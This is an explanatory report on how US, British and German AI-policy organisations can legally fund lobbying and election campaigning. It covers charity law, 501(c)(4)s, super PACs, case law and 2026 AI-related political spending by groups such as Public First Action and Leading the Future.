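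The founder of a private AI company can also get a much smaller tax deduction for giving shares to a private foundation than to a public charity. Donors to a private foundation may deduct the market value of "qualified appreciated stock", which generally means publicly traded shares. For other property, they may deduct only the lower of its cost and its market value, according to CLA's *Essential Tax Guidelines for Managing a Grant-Making Private Foundation*. A founder who paid $10,000 for unlisted shares now worth $10 million could therefore deduct only $10,000 for giving them to a foundation. Giving them to a public charity or donor-advised fund would generally bring a deduction based on their full value.

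An LLC is an ordinary company, so it can make grants, invest in businesses and support political causes. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan chose this form for the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative. Nonprofit Quarterly quotes Zuckerberg as writing that they received "no tax benefit from transferring our shares" to it. An LLC's owners can generally take a deduction when the company gives to a charity, which helps explain why the Stanford Social Innovation Review describes the extra tax burden as relatively small. Owners also keep more control and privacy than a foundation would allow.

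A donor who gives money to a 501(c)(4), personally or through an LLC, never gets the charitable deduction, which is worth up to 35 cents on the dollar in 2026.

### Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, advises donors and recommends grants, including many for work on AI risks. Its main funders are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who also cover its operating costs, according to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, a page from before the change of name. It uses nearly every option in the table. As Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* explains, the staff who investigate and recommend grants work for an LLC, whose board includes Tuna and Moskovitz. The money itself comes from several other entities:

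- the Good Ventures Foundation, which is Tuna and Moskovitz's private foundation
- Coefficient Giving Advisors, a public charity
- donor-advised funds
- the Coefficient Giving Action Fund, a 501(c)(4)

In *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, co-founder Karnofsky (2017) explained why the organisation chose to be an LLC. A private foundation would have made gifts toward operating costs deductible, but it would have limited the time staff could spend on opportunities outside the 501(c)(3) world, such as investments and grants to 501(c)(4)s. The organisation had already recommended an investment in Impossible Foods and support for a housing advocacy group, and Karnofsky could imagine recommending support for district attorney candidates who favoured criminal justice reform. He still expected the vast majority of recommendations to be eligible for 501(c)(3) money.

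The same staff can therefore match each grant to a suitable source. Good Ventures could give general support to an AI think tank that does some lobbying, or up to $400,000 to the testing project described above. It could not pay for a campaign meant only to pass an AI bill, but the Action Fund could. The Action Fund lets grantees use its money for direct and grassroots lobbying, according to *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*, a profile on Grantable, a website for grant seekers. The fund also has its own lobbyists. Legis1, which tracks federal disclosures, reports two filings that name four lobbyists for the fund but no particular area of interest.

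### The Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) campaigns on the risks of AI and also makes grants. The IRS treats it as a publicly supported charity, according to GiveRadar's *Future of Life Institute*, even though one donor has supplied most of its money. That donor, Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a very large gift in 2021. FLI's tax filings, as reproduced in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, show $670.5 million in contributions that year. That is about 94% of the contributions it reported from 2014 to 2024.

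The Future of Life Institute (FLI) accepts no money from AI companies or governments, and Buterin has no role in its decisions, according to its *Finances*. It spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million on grants and $5.8 million on media and outreach. If FLI has made the 501(h) election, a budget this large lets it spend up to $1 million a year on lobbying, the most the election allows, with no more than $250,000 of that going to grassroots lobbying. Most of its outreach could not then ask people to contact legislators about specific legislation.

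As a public charity, FLI can hire lobbyists, which a private foundation generally couldn't do without paying the tax. Federal filings show about $450,000 of lobbying on its behalf through March 2026, according to Congress.wiki's *Future of Life Institute*. The filings use the definitions in lobbying law, so the figure can't be directly compared with FLI's limit under the tax code. FLI has also given $25,000 to Future Coalition, a 501(c)(4), for advocacy on "human-centered" AI, according to a list of its grants compiled by Siviq. If the money was for lobbying, it would count toward FLI's limit. A private foundation could have made the grant only if it exercised expenditure responsibility and barred Future Coalition from using the money to lobby.

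### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit parent of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Despite its name, it is legally a public charity, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). In January 2026 its assets were worth roughly $130 billion, mostly the paper value of a 26% stake in the company.

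Private foundations generally have to pay out 5% of their assets each year. The OpenAI Foundation has no minimum payout, though 5% of its $130 billion would be about $6.5 billion. It also avoids other rules specific to private foundations, including a tax on "excess business holdings", which Nonprofit Law Blog's *Private Foundation Rules* lists among the penalties. That tax might have made it difficult to keep such a large stake in one company.

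Public charity status also gives the OpenAI Foundation more freedom to fund lobbying than Good Ventures has. It could earmark a grant to another charity for lobbying on an AI bill, but under the 501(h) election such grants would count toward a lobbying limit of at most $1 million a year, which is tiny relative to its assets. General support grants do not count toward the limit because they are not earmarked for lobbying.

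In December 2025 the foundation announced $40.5 million in unrestricted grants to more than 200 nonprofits, including $450,000 to PICO California, a network of faith and community groups. PICO's director told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the grant put no limits on advocacy beyond the usual 501(c)(3) rules. PICO belongs to a coalition that has criticised OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI has subpoenaed some of the coalition's members, but PICO plans to keep pressing the foundation to give more.

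## Who pays for US advocacy that charities cannot fund?

Companies and wealthy individuals supply most of the money for the lobbying and electioneering that charities can't fund. They give it to 501(c)(4) organisations and super PACs.

### What a 501(c)(4) may do

Besides lobbying without limit, a 501(c)(4) can endorse candidates, take sides on ballot measures and run partisan get-out-the-vote drives, as the law firm Steptoe explains. But it can lose its tax exemption if it engages in too much political activity.

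Nobody knows exactly how much election campaigning a 501(c)(4) may do. The tax code requires it to operate "exclusively" for social welfare, but a 1959 Treasury regulation accepts a group that is "primarily engaged" in social welfare. Under the regulation, campaigning for or against candidates doesn't count as social welfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Freedom Path, Inc. v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025), the IRS concluded in 1981 that a 501(c)(4) may campaign as long as this isn't its primary activity, and in 2015 the agency's commissioner put the limit at 49% of the group's spending. No regulation contains that figure. Tuck, Dickerson and Reid (2025), in *Nonprofits Face Uncertainty Over Political Activity Rules*, read IRS guidance and past practice as suggesting 40%, and Steptoe notes that some people recommend 30%.

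A 501(c)(4) doesn't have to name its donors publicly, but groups that exist mainly to influence elections do, under section 527 of the tax code. These groups include super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they act independently of candidates and parties. Super PACs resulted from two court decisions in 2010. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court let corporations, including incorporated 501(c)(4)s, spend without limit on elections. In *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, an appeals court allowed committees that spend independently to accept unlimited contributions.

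| | Public charity | 501(c)(4) | Super PAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Limited | Unlimited | Allowed, but elections must be its main purpose |
| Supporting candidates | Banned | Allowed as a secondary activity | Unlimited, if independent of the candidates |
| Charitable deduction for donors | Yes | No | No |
| Duty to name donors publicly | Generally none | Generally none | Yes |

A donor can fund a super PAC anonymously through a 501(c)(4). The *Amici Curiae Brief* (2026) by Campaign Legal Center and CREW, two watchdog groups that want more disclosure, describes how this works. The donor gives $1 million to a 501(c)(4), which passes it to a super PAC. The super PAC reports the 501(c)(4) as the source, so voters never learn who supplied the money. The transfer does count toward the limit on the 501(c)(4)'s own campaigning. Groups that don't disclose their donors, most of them 501(c)(4)s,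 have spent more than $4.3 billion on federal elections since 2010.

### Sister organisations

The example group from earlier sections could carry out all five of its activities by using all three types of organization. A charity would publish the technical research and the report on licensing, a sister 501(c)(4) would lobby for the AI bill and campaign for a pause, and a super PAC would back candidates.

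The charity and the 501(c)(4) can share a name, an office and staff, but each has to pay for its own work. Steptoe advises them to document political and lobbying work separately and to sign a cost-sharing agreement. Suppose they share a policy director who earns $160,000 and spends a quarter of her time lobbying for the 501(c)(4). The 501(c)(4) should pay $40,000 of her salary, along with its share of her benefits and the rent. If the charity paid her whole salary, it would be funding the lobbying, and if she had spent that time helping a candidate instead, it could lose its tax exemption. Steptoe recommends the same separation between a 501(c)(4) and a super PAC.

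Several AI organisations have such a pair. The Center for AI Safety, a charity that works to reduce the risks of AI, has a sister organisation called the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?* (Eevee🔹, 2025), a post on a forum for people interested in effective altruism, reproduces a list of policy groups that describes the Action Fund as looking for funding. The list also mentions a 501(c)(4) linked to the Future of Life Institute, and large grants from Open Philanthropy to both the charity and the 501(c)(4) of Americans for Responsible Innovation.

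In the discussion below the list, Eevee🔹 argued that individuals should generally favour 501(c)(4)s because big foundations can more easily fill funding gaps at charities. Another participant thought that some gifts to politicians and political committees would do about five times as much good as gifts to the best 501(c)(4)s, but warned that these political gifts would be public.

### Two court decisions

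In October 2024 a federal appeals court narrowed the meaning of "social welfare" in a case unrelated to politics. A network of health care providers in Houston wanted 501(c)(4) status. Commercial insurers covered about 80% of its patients through employers' health plans, and it offered nothing to people without insurance. Judge Haynes (2024) wrote for the Fifth Circuit in *Memorial Hermann Accountable Care Organization v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* that an organisation with a single substantial purpose other than social welfare does not qualify for the exemption, however much good it otherwise does.

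The Supreme Court had adopted this test in 1945 for a tax exemption worded like the one for charities. The Fifth Circuit saw no reason to read "operated exclusively" differently in 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(4). The Supreme Court had also recently ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of the law, so the judges didn't have to follow the Treasury's reading of "exclusively" as "primarily".

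If courts apply this test to campaigning, a 501(c)(4) that spends 30% of its budget on candidates could lose its exemption, even though it would be safe under the 49% limit. But the judges wrote in a footnote that the Houston network would have lost under either test, and they didn't say how much counts as substantial. A group that wanted to campaign could therefore argue that the decision doesn't settle its case.

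Freedom Path, a Texas group, brought the other case. It applied for 501(c)(4) status in 2011 and told the IRS that it would spend nothing on elections. In 2012 it paid for advertisements and mailings that favoured Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah. According to Current Federal Tax Developments' *District Court Finds IRS Standards for § 501(c)(4) Status Unconstitutionally Vague* (2025), the IRS first classed about 60% of the group's spending that year as campaigning, and an appeals officer later lowered this to 52%. Campaign Legal Center and CREW classed 84% of the group's direct spending on advertisements and mailings as campaigning, while Freedom Path's narrower definition gives 39%.

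Judge Jia Cobb ruled on September 30, 2025 that the IRS's standards were unconstitutionally vague as applied to Freedom Path. The agency had no settled limit on how much campaigning it allowed. Cobb wrote that "the IRS cannot even agree with itself on the answer", a line quoted in the law firm Covington's *Tax exemption and constitutional vagueness* (2025). The agency also had no clear way to decide what counted as campaigning. It weighed 11 factors, much like those it applies to charities' issue advertising, but had no rule for how much weight to give each.

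Cobb did not grant Freedom Path its exemption, because neither side had offered an acceptable replacement for these standards. Instead, Cobb asked both sides to propose new ones. Sending the case back to the IRS would have been futile, as Leddy explains in *Cloudy Future for 501(c)(4) Orgs*, because Congress has used its spending laws since the 2016 fiscal year to forbid the agency to issue general guidance on the question.

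By March 2026 the court had several proposals for how much campaigning a 501(c)(4) may do. Freedom Path suggested thresholds of 49% and 100%, the second of which would hardly limit campaigning. The IRS wanted campaigning to be "no substantial part" of a group's activity. It had argued earlier in the case that this means significantly less than 49%, without giving a number. Campaign Legal Center and CREW supported neither side and argued that "exclusively" allows no campaigning at all. Under their reading, a group that wanted to spend money on elections would have to do so through a section 527 organisation and name its donors.

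At a hearing on May 12, the government asked Cobb not to set a bright-line test, according to Law360's *Freedom Path, Inc v. Internal Revenue Service et al*. Campaign Legal Center's *Demanding Disclosure from Dark Money Nonprofits (Freedom Path v. IRS)* lists the case as active.

The 2025 ruling applies only to Freedom Path, but two lawyers quoted by Leddy expect the standards that emerge from the case to guide the IRS informally. A new 501(c)(4) only has to notify the IRS that it exists. The lawyers point out that it can also apply for a letter confirming its exemption and rely on that letter for as long as its activities do not change materially.

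Neither decision limits lobbying, so they pose little risk to an AI group that uses its 501(c)(4) only to press for legislation. But a group that also gives to super PACs has to guess how much it can safely give.

### Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action

Early in 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave $20 million to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that supports stronger AI safeguards. The same network includes three super PACs: Public First; Defending Our Values, which backs Republicans; and Jobs and Democracy, which backs Democrats. Journalists widely assumed that Anthropic's money would pay for the super PACs' campaigns.

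The AI newsletter Transformer reported in *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* that this was wrong. Anthropic had prohibited the group from using the gift to influence federal elections, but revealed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law against political contributions by government contractors.

Anthropic had given Public First Action $40 million by the election, according to Gage (2026, *The AI Factions*). The company required that its money not go to elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to a super PAC that supports AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*).

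The restriction still lets Public First Action use the money to lobby and to try to change public opinion. In July it announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Anthropic's money could pay for work like this if the work stayed out of federal elections.

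A restricted gift can also let a 501(c)(4) spend more of other donors' money on elections, because the IRS compares campaigning with everything else the group does. Suppose Public First Action spent $40 million on lobbying and public education. The table shows how much more it could spend on elections under each reading of the law, if the IRS looked only at spending.

| Limit on campaigning | Most it could spend on elections |
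|---|---|
| 49% of all spending | $38.4 million |
| 40% | $26.7 million |
| 30% | $17.1 million |
| No substantial part | No fixed figure |
| None at all | $0 |

The group would still have to raise this money from donors who let it be spent on elections. When Transformer published its report, federal filings showed a single $50,000 contribution from Public First Action to one of the super PACs.

The boundary between educating the public and influencing an election is also unclear. Public First Action ran an advertisement saying that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking viewers to call him about AI safeguards. Transformer notes that this isn't necessarily political activity, because it doesn't directly tell anyone how to vote. The 11 factors that the IRS used against Freedom Path could support either conclusion, because the advertisement praised a sitting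 congressman by name in an election year but asked viewers to call him about a policy issue.

### Leading the Future and Guardrails Alliance

Leading the Future is a super PAC that wants light regulation of AI and a single national law that overrides state laws. It started in August 2025 with around $100 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to Gage. Its affiliated super PACs include Think Big, which supports Democrats; American Mission, which supports Republicans; and Building the Future, which supports data centres.

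Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff objected, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). The super PAC received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that by mid-October the network had spent $28.4 million on races and still had more than $20 million.

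Super PACs disclose their donors only at intervals. Building the Future reported no donations up to September 30, but by mid-October it had spent $400,000 on a Senate race in South Carolina. Hashim and Irwin conclude that it must have raised some money after the reporting period ended.

A 501(c)(4) outside this network, led by Taylor Budowich, a former deputy chief of staff to President Trump, also planned to oppose strict regulation and said it would spend $100 million. Transformer points out that most of this money can't go to political campaigns, because the group must follow the same rules as Public First Action.

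Guardrails Alliance, which combines a super PAC with a 501(c)(4), supports AI regulation and mainly campaigns against candidates backed by the AI industry, including some Democrats. The two entities had raised $11.7 million by mid-October, according to Curi. Gage lists AI industry employees and two organisations of teachers and academics, the AFT and the AAUP, among the group's backers. Only the super PAC has to disclose its donors.

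### What the two sides spent in 2026

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. The Public First network spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan. Sledge's analysis of federal records gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million, or 42% of everything the two networks spent in the primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so neither network gained much from its spending.

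By Gage's count, Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered in November. Most of the Democrats Public First supported won, and most of the Republicans it supported lost. Guardrails Alliance opposed five general-election candidates, all of whom lost. But Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the money's effect is hard to separate from the national swing.

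Estimates of the total vary because they count different things. The largest, from Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), counts gifts to political groups even if the groups had not spent them.

| Source and date | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign Legal Center, September 29 | Over $180 million | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and groups with undisclosed donors |
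| Curi, October 14 | $48 million | Spending by AI safety groups and individual donors |
| Sledge, October 29 | $50.7 million | Spending by the Leading the Future and Public First networks in the primaries |
| Stan, November 5 | $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats |
| Gage, November 6 | $72.3 million | Spending by AI super PACs, with $44.4 million on the side of regulation and $27.9 million on the side of industry |

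The groups had until December 3 to report on the last weeks of the campaign, so the two November totals may change.

In the spring, Transformer had expected supporters of regulation to be outspent by even more without Anthropic's money. But by Gage's figures, they outspent the industry side by about $16 million. Much of their money came from people who work in technology. One committee, Dream NYC, received money from staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street, and Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, supported another ally.

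These sums are large for a single issue but small compared with total spending on the election. Outside groups of all kinds spent $3.69 billion on House and Senate races, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026), so AI super PACs accounted for about 2% of it. Gage's total covers only the super PACs' "independent expenditures", federal election law's term for spending that openly supports or opposes a candidate, so it leaves out what 501(c)(4)s spent on lobbying and on advertisements like the one about Gottheimer.

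## Can a British charity campaign for AI regulation?

An English charity may campaign for AI regulation if this helps it achieve a charitable purpose, such as advancing education or saving lives. The law sets no percentage limit on how much of its budget it can spend on campaigning. But an organisation that exists to get an AI law passed can't be a charity, however little it spends on lobbying.

### Why changing the law is not a charitable purpose

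Each of a charity's purposes must fall within one of 13 descriptions in the Charities Act and benefit the public. An organisation with a political purpose, such as changing a law or a government policy, cannot be a charity, even if its other purposes are charitable.

The usual explanation for why a charity cannot exist to change the law dates from 1917, when Lord Parker said in *Bowman v Secular Society* that a court has "no means of judging" whether a change in the law would benefit the public. In *National Anti-Vivisection Society v IRC* (1948), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, applied the rule and held that a society that wanted to abolish experiments on live animals was not a charity.

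The judges in that case did weigh the public benefit, however. Lewison (2008) pointed out in *Hanchett-Stamford v Attorney General & Ors* that they compared the animals' suffering with the value of medical research and concluded that the research mattered more. Lord Wright and Lord Simonds also gave a different reason for the rule, that a court must assume the law is right as it stands.

Lord Porter dissented, objecting that the campaign against slavery would have been charitable only as long as its supporters didn't ask for a change in the law. *Murky Waters, Muddled Thinking*, a paper on the New Zealand courts' website, calls his dissent "admirable". His objection applies equally to AI. A group that persuades companies to test their models for dangerous abilities might be charitable, but a group that exists to make Parliament require the same tests would not be.

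Amnesty International put some of its human rights work into a trust that it hoped would qualify as a charity. In *McGovern v Attorney-General* (1982), Mr Justice Slade ruled that the trust was political because its main objects included changing laws and government policies. He accepted that research into human rights could be charitable. In *In re Koeppler's Will Trusts* (1986), he explained that Amnesty's research would have qualified on its own, but it was an adjunct to the trust's political purposes. A programme of AI safety research could therefore be charitable at a research institute but not at a group founded to change the law.

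Slade also reasoned that courts would intrude on Parliament's role if they decided which changes in the law were good for the public. Lewison found this the most persuasive justification. It also avoids the problem with Lord Parker's explanation, which is that the judges in 1948 had shown that a court can weigh these questions.

Lewison's own case concerned a league that had campaigned since 1914 against the use of performing animals. The league claimed that the bills it supported would only enforce existing laws against cruelty. He found that it wanted a complete ban, which would need new legislation, so it wasn't a charity. An AI group that described a statutory pause as a way of enforcing existing safety law would probably be denied charitable status too.

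Courts in some other Commonwealth countries have since abandoned the English rule, but English tribunals still apply it.

### What the Charity Commission allows

The Charity Commission's *Campaigning and political activity guidance for charities*, known as CC9, separates "campaigning" from "political activity". Campaigning includes raising awareness, changing public attitudes and pressing for the enforcement of existing laws. Political activity means trying to change or preserve the law, or the policies and decisions of public bodies, including foreign governments, the European Union and the United Nations.

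Charities may campaign for their purposes without limit. They may also carry out political activity in support of those purposes, as long as it isn't their continuing and sole activity. Pressure on private companies doesn't count as political. Asking an AI developer to publish its safety tests is therefore campaigning, but asking ministers to make publication compulsory is political activity. So is asking the UN for an AI treaty, even before negotiations begin. In the United States, a request made that early would not count as lobbying.

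CC9 describes an established charity that preserves an English village and decides to put all its resources into political activity for a time to fight a large development. The trustees, who are legally responsible for running the charity, don't know how long the fight will last, so they agree to review the decision regularly. An AI charity could similarly devote a year to one bill, but political activity with no realistic end date can start to look like the reason the charity exists.

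According to CC9, an organisation that wants to campaign primarily through political activity can't become a charity. A new group has less freedom than the village charity because it has no earlier work to show that it exists for something other than politics.

Trustees must have reasonable grounds to expect that a campaign will help the charity's purposes, weigh its benefits against its cost and risks, and be able to explain their decision. The Charity Commission found a breach of trust when a charity for young people paid for a newspaper advertisement for an anti-war demonstration, because the advertisement had too little to do with the charity's purpose. A homelessness charity that paid for an advertisement calling for an AI pause would have the same problem.

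Claims in a campaign must be accurate and supported by good evidence. A charity may use emotive material, and it doesn't have to set out its full case in every advertisement. It could warn that advanced AI might cause mass deaths, but its trustees should be able to produce evidence for this if the Commission asks.

A charity may support a policy that a party also supports, but it can't support the party. If Labour asks an AI charity to comment on its draft manifesto, the charity may do so as long as it comments only on AI and makes the same offer to the other main parties. It may also publish how MPs voted on an AI bill to try to change those MPs' minds. In the United States, publishing a similar voting record could look like electioneering.

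The Charity Commission upholds few complaints about political activity and usually responds to violations with advice. Trustees who deliberately misuse substantial funds for improper political activity may have to repay the money, and in extreme cases the Commission can remove an organisation from the register. In February 2026, before elections in Wales and for some English councils, the Commission promised in its post *Charities and campaigning* to keep defending charities' right to campaign.

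Scottish statute expressly denies charitable status only to political parties and bodies that exist to advance one, while Northern Ireland, like England, denies it to any body with a political purpose, according to the Charity Commission for Northern Ireland's *Guidance on Charities and Politics*.

### Research and education

Most charitable think tanks register as educational charities, which limits how they can argue. In 1994 Peter Southwood and a fellow trustee set up a trust to educate the public about militarism and disarmament. The trust also aimed to propose policies for disarmament and for moving money from military to civilian use. The Charity Commission refused to register it, and the Court of Appeal upheld the refusal in 2000.

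According to *Charity*, the Law Gazette's report of the case, the judges found that the trustees wanted to teach the public their own views. The court accepted that peace is generally preferable to war. But it couldn't decide whether disarmament was the best way to secure peace, and thought that trying to do so would usurp the government's role. An AI trust would have the same difficulty if it taught that a pause is the best way to prevent a catastrophe.

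In *The International Foundation for Therapeutic and Counselling Choice v The Charity Commission* (2025), the First-tier Tribunal applied similar reasoning to a group that wanted to teach about sexuality and Christian ethics. The Tribunal held that giving people information to lead them to specific conclusions is not education in charity law, and neither is raising awareness to build support for a campaign. The group's invitation to sign a declaration of its beliefs also counted against it. A course on AI risk that ended by asking students to sign a petition to pause AI development could face the same objection.

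Think tanks can still reach firm conclusions and recommend new laws. In the Charity Commission's *Yes, political think tanks deserve their charitable status* (2024), Orlando Fraser, then its chair, wrote that researchers should keep an open mind and not predetermine their conclusions, but that the Commission would rarely intervene over claims of political bias. A left-leaning think tank doesn't break the law just because it often favours left-leaning solutions.

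The Charity Commission was stricter in its *Regulatory alert issued to charitable think tanks* (2018), which it has since withdrawn. There it told trustees to make sure everything they published was "balanced and neutral", and it objected to events at which all the speakers agreed.

Individual cases suggest where the limit lies:

- The Commission accepted that the fact-checking group Full Fact could be educational if it analysed facts rigorously and had its work independently reviewed, according to Solicitors Journal's *Informing the education debate*.
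- It gave the Institute of Economic Affairs an official warning over a report advocating a hard Brexit. It withdrew the warning after the think tank took the report off its website, as Civil Society, a magazine about charities, reported.
- After the Commission examined the Global Warming Policy Foundation, which is sceptical of climate policy, a separate non-charitable organisation was the solution. The Charity Commission's *The Global Warming Policy Foundation* explains that this left the charity to focus on educational research.

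The example group's report on licensing frontier models should therefore be safe if its researchers were free to conclude that licensing was a bad idea. The group could also argue more freely for one side if it had a charitable purpose other than education, such as saving lives. Under Commission guidance quoted by Civil Society, promoting a point of view can further another charitable aim, even though it doesn't count as education.

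### A charity for an AI pause

CC9 gives several examples of groups similar to one founded to win a pause in AI development. The Commission would refuse to register a group set up to oppose a new airport runway, but it would accept an environmental charity that opposed the government's airports policy as part of wider work. It would also refuse a group set up to prevent all abortions, because this would require a change in the law.

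A group seeking a pause in AI development would do best to argue that companies could stop voluntarily. Charity law doesn't treat pressure on companies as political, so a group that only tried to persuade AI developers would have a better case. But if its leaflets demanded legislation or a treaty, the Charity Commission could use them as evidence that its real purpose was political.

The group would also have to show that a pause would benefit the public. In 1948 the judges counted the loss of medical research against a ban on vivisection. The Commission could similarly ask what medicines a pause in AI development might delay. It would have to compare this loss with a disputed risk of catastrophe, which is the kind of judgement that courts usually leave to Parliament.

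Better wording in the group's constitution would not be enough. *When model charitable objects are not charitable*, an article by the law firm Birketts, describes a group called FFL that used the Commission's model wording for human rights charities. The Tribunal called FFL "a political organ". The evidence showed that its founders had set it up to get American money for lawsuits against the British government's Covid lockdowns.

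A charity that exists to reduce deaths from new technologies would have a much stronger case. It could study AI accidents, train safety researchers and advise hospitals on using AI. It could also campaign for a pause, as long as its trustees had good reason to think this would help. The campaign might be the most prominent part of its work, but the charity would still have a reason to exist if the campaign failed.

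### Spending before elections

Charities, like all other organisations, must also follow the rules for "non-party campaigners", which the Lobbying Act 2014 tightened and the Elections Act 2022 amended. The rules cover spending in the run-up to an election on certain activities, some only when aimed at the public, that people could reasonably regard as intended to influence how voters choose between parties or types of candidate. Withers' *Electoral Commission publishes new guidance for non-party campaigners* notes that this includes candidates who support a particular policy. An advertisement asking people to vote for candidates who would license frontier AI could therefore count even if it named nobody.

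A charity that follows charity law will rarely run such an advertisement. But the Charity Commission's *Charities, elections and referendums* warns that a charity might have to register if its material suggests which candidates or parties support its policies.

The requirements increase with spending:

| Spending on regulated campaigning | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| Over £700 | Spending and donation rules apply, and foreign organisations can't spend more |
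| Over £10,000 across the UK | The campaigner must register with the Electoral Commission |
| Over £20,000 in England, or £10,000 in Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland | It must also record its spending and donations |
| About £700,000 across the UK | It has reached the maximum, of which at most £586,548.60 can go on England |

Bates Wells' *New spending limits for non-party campaigners* gives the maximum, and Civil Society's *Government publishes guidance on non-party campaigning* gives the reporting thresholds. The limits are lower for a campaign aimed at helping one particular party. Staff costs count towards the £10,000 threshold, according to OSCR's *When does electoral law apply to charities?* (2025), so one policy officer's pay for a few months' work on a regulated campaign could push a small group over it.

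The limits also cover spending before the election date is known. The prime minister called the general election of 4 July 2024 in May of that year, but the period for parties had begun on 6 July 2023, according to the Institute for Government. A group that expects to campaign therefore needs to keep records before an election is called.

British groups may spend far less than American super PACs. The Public First network's $15 million for one candidate in New York was more than 15 times what a non-party campaigner may spend across the whole UK. The Communications Act 2003 also bans political advertising on television and radio, including advertisements meant to influence opinion on matters of public controversy.

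Under new election rules in the Representation of the People Bill, campaigners as well as parties would have to check where their donations come from, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *New Representation of the People Bill*. Picton and Hawley (2026) reported in *Loose ends* that the House of Lords was still examining the bill in late November 2026, and that the government had by then proposed almost 300 amendments.

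The Ethics and Integrity Commission has separately proposed a public register of every organisation that lobbies the government, including charities. Registered organisations might have to pay a fee, though small charities would pay little or nothing. NCVO, which represents charities, warned that fear and paperwork could discourage small groups from speaking up (Civil Society, *Lobbying register proposals could have ‘chilling effect’, charities warn*, 2026). It would prefer officials to record lobbying meetings instead. Groups with overseas backers must already consider whether they need to sign up to the UK's foreign influence register.

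### The five activities in England

If the example group moved to London and registered as a charity, the rules would apply to its work as follows:

| Activity | Can the charity do it? | Do the election rules apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research on AI safety | Yes, if the public benefits from it | No |
| Report recommending licences for frontier models | Yes, if the conclusion wasn't predetermined | Rarely |
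| Asking MPs to vote for a named AI bill | Yes, as a means to its purpose | Rarely |
| Public campaign for a pause | Yes, as part of wider work | Only if it could seem intended to influence votes |
| Backing candidates | No | Yes, for any group that does this |

If the American version of the group had made the 501(h) election, it could spend only $300,000 of its $3 million on lobbying. The English charity could spend far more in the year of an important vote, including on appeals for the public to write to their MPs, but it would have to justify the spending as a way to further its charitable purpose.

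### How British AI groups are set up

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society and recommends ways to regulate it, is part of the Nuffield Foundation, an endowed charity that also funds research on education, welfare and justice. The institute can press for AI legislation as part of the foundation's wider charitable work, and the foundation's trustees are responsible for ensuring that it complies with charity law.

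ControlAI, a London campaign group, asks politicians to support binding rules on the most powerful AI systems and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. PauseAI wants an international treaty to halt the development of the most powerful models. A group that exists to win laws or treaties like these can't be an English charity.

Instead of being a charity, a campaign group can become a company limited by guarantee, which has members but no shareholders and can be set up never to distribute profits. It may then lobby as much as it likes and support candidates within the limits of election law. A charity can work alongside such a company, as American 501(c)(3) organisations do with 501(c)(4) organisations, but it must make sure that the charity's money pays only for charitable work.

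A non-charity can't use Gift Aid, the scheme that lets a charity reclaim basic-rate income tax on donations. Suppose a donor who pays the top 45% rate wants an AI charity to receive £100,000. She gives £80,000, the charity claims £20,000 from the government, and she gets £25,000 back through her own tax return, so the gift costs her £55,000. Giving a campaign company £100,000 would cost her the full amount.

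Charitable status can also make it easier to open and keep a bank account. In its 2025 decision, the Tribunal mentioned this among the benefits that mattered to the group it turned down, along with Gift Aid and the state's endorsement.

Campaign companies also find it harder to get grants. A charitable foundation can spend money only on its own charitable purposes, so it must restrict any grant to such a company to charitable work. It could pay the company to study accidents involving AI, but it couldn't give unrestricted money that the company could spend on a campaign to change the law. The company therefore has to find other donors for its main work, and those donors get no tax relief.

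## Can a German charity campaign for AI regulation?

A German charity may campaign for an AI law if the campaign serves a purpose that the tax code recognises. AI safety is not a recognised purpose, so the charity has to connect its demands to one that is, such as consumer protection. German law sets no percentage limit on political work, but the courts expect it to remain secondary to the charity's other work. A German charity that spent a whole year campaigning on a single bill, as an English charity sometimes may, would risk losing its charitable status.

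### A status from the tax office

Sections 51 to 68 of the Fiscal Code set the rules for German public-benefit status, or Gemeinnützigkeit, which associations, companies and foundations can all have. The local tax office decides who qualifies, as Germany has no equivalent of the Charity Commission. It checks that the organisation's statutes set out a qualifying purpose, and later that its work matches them.

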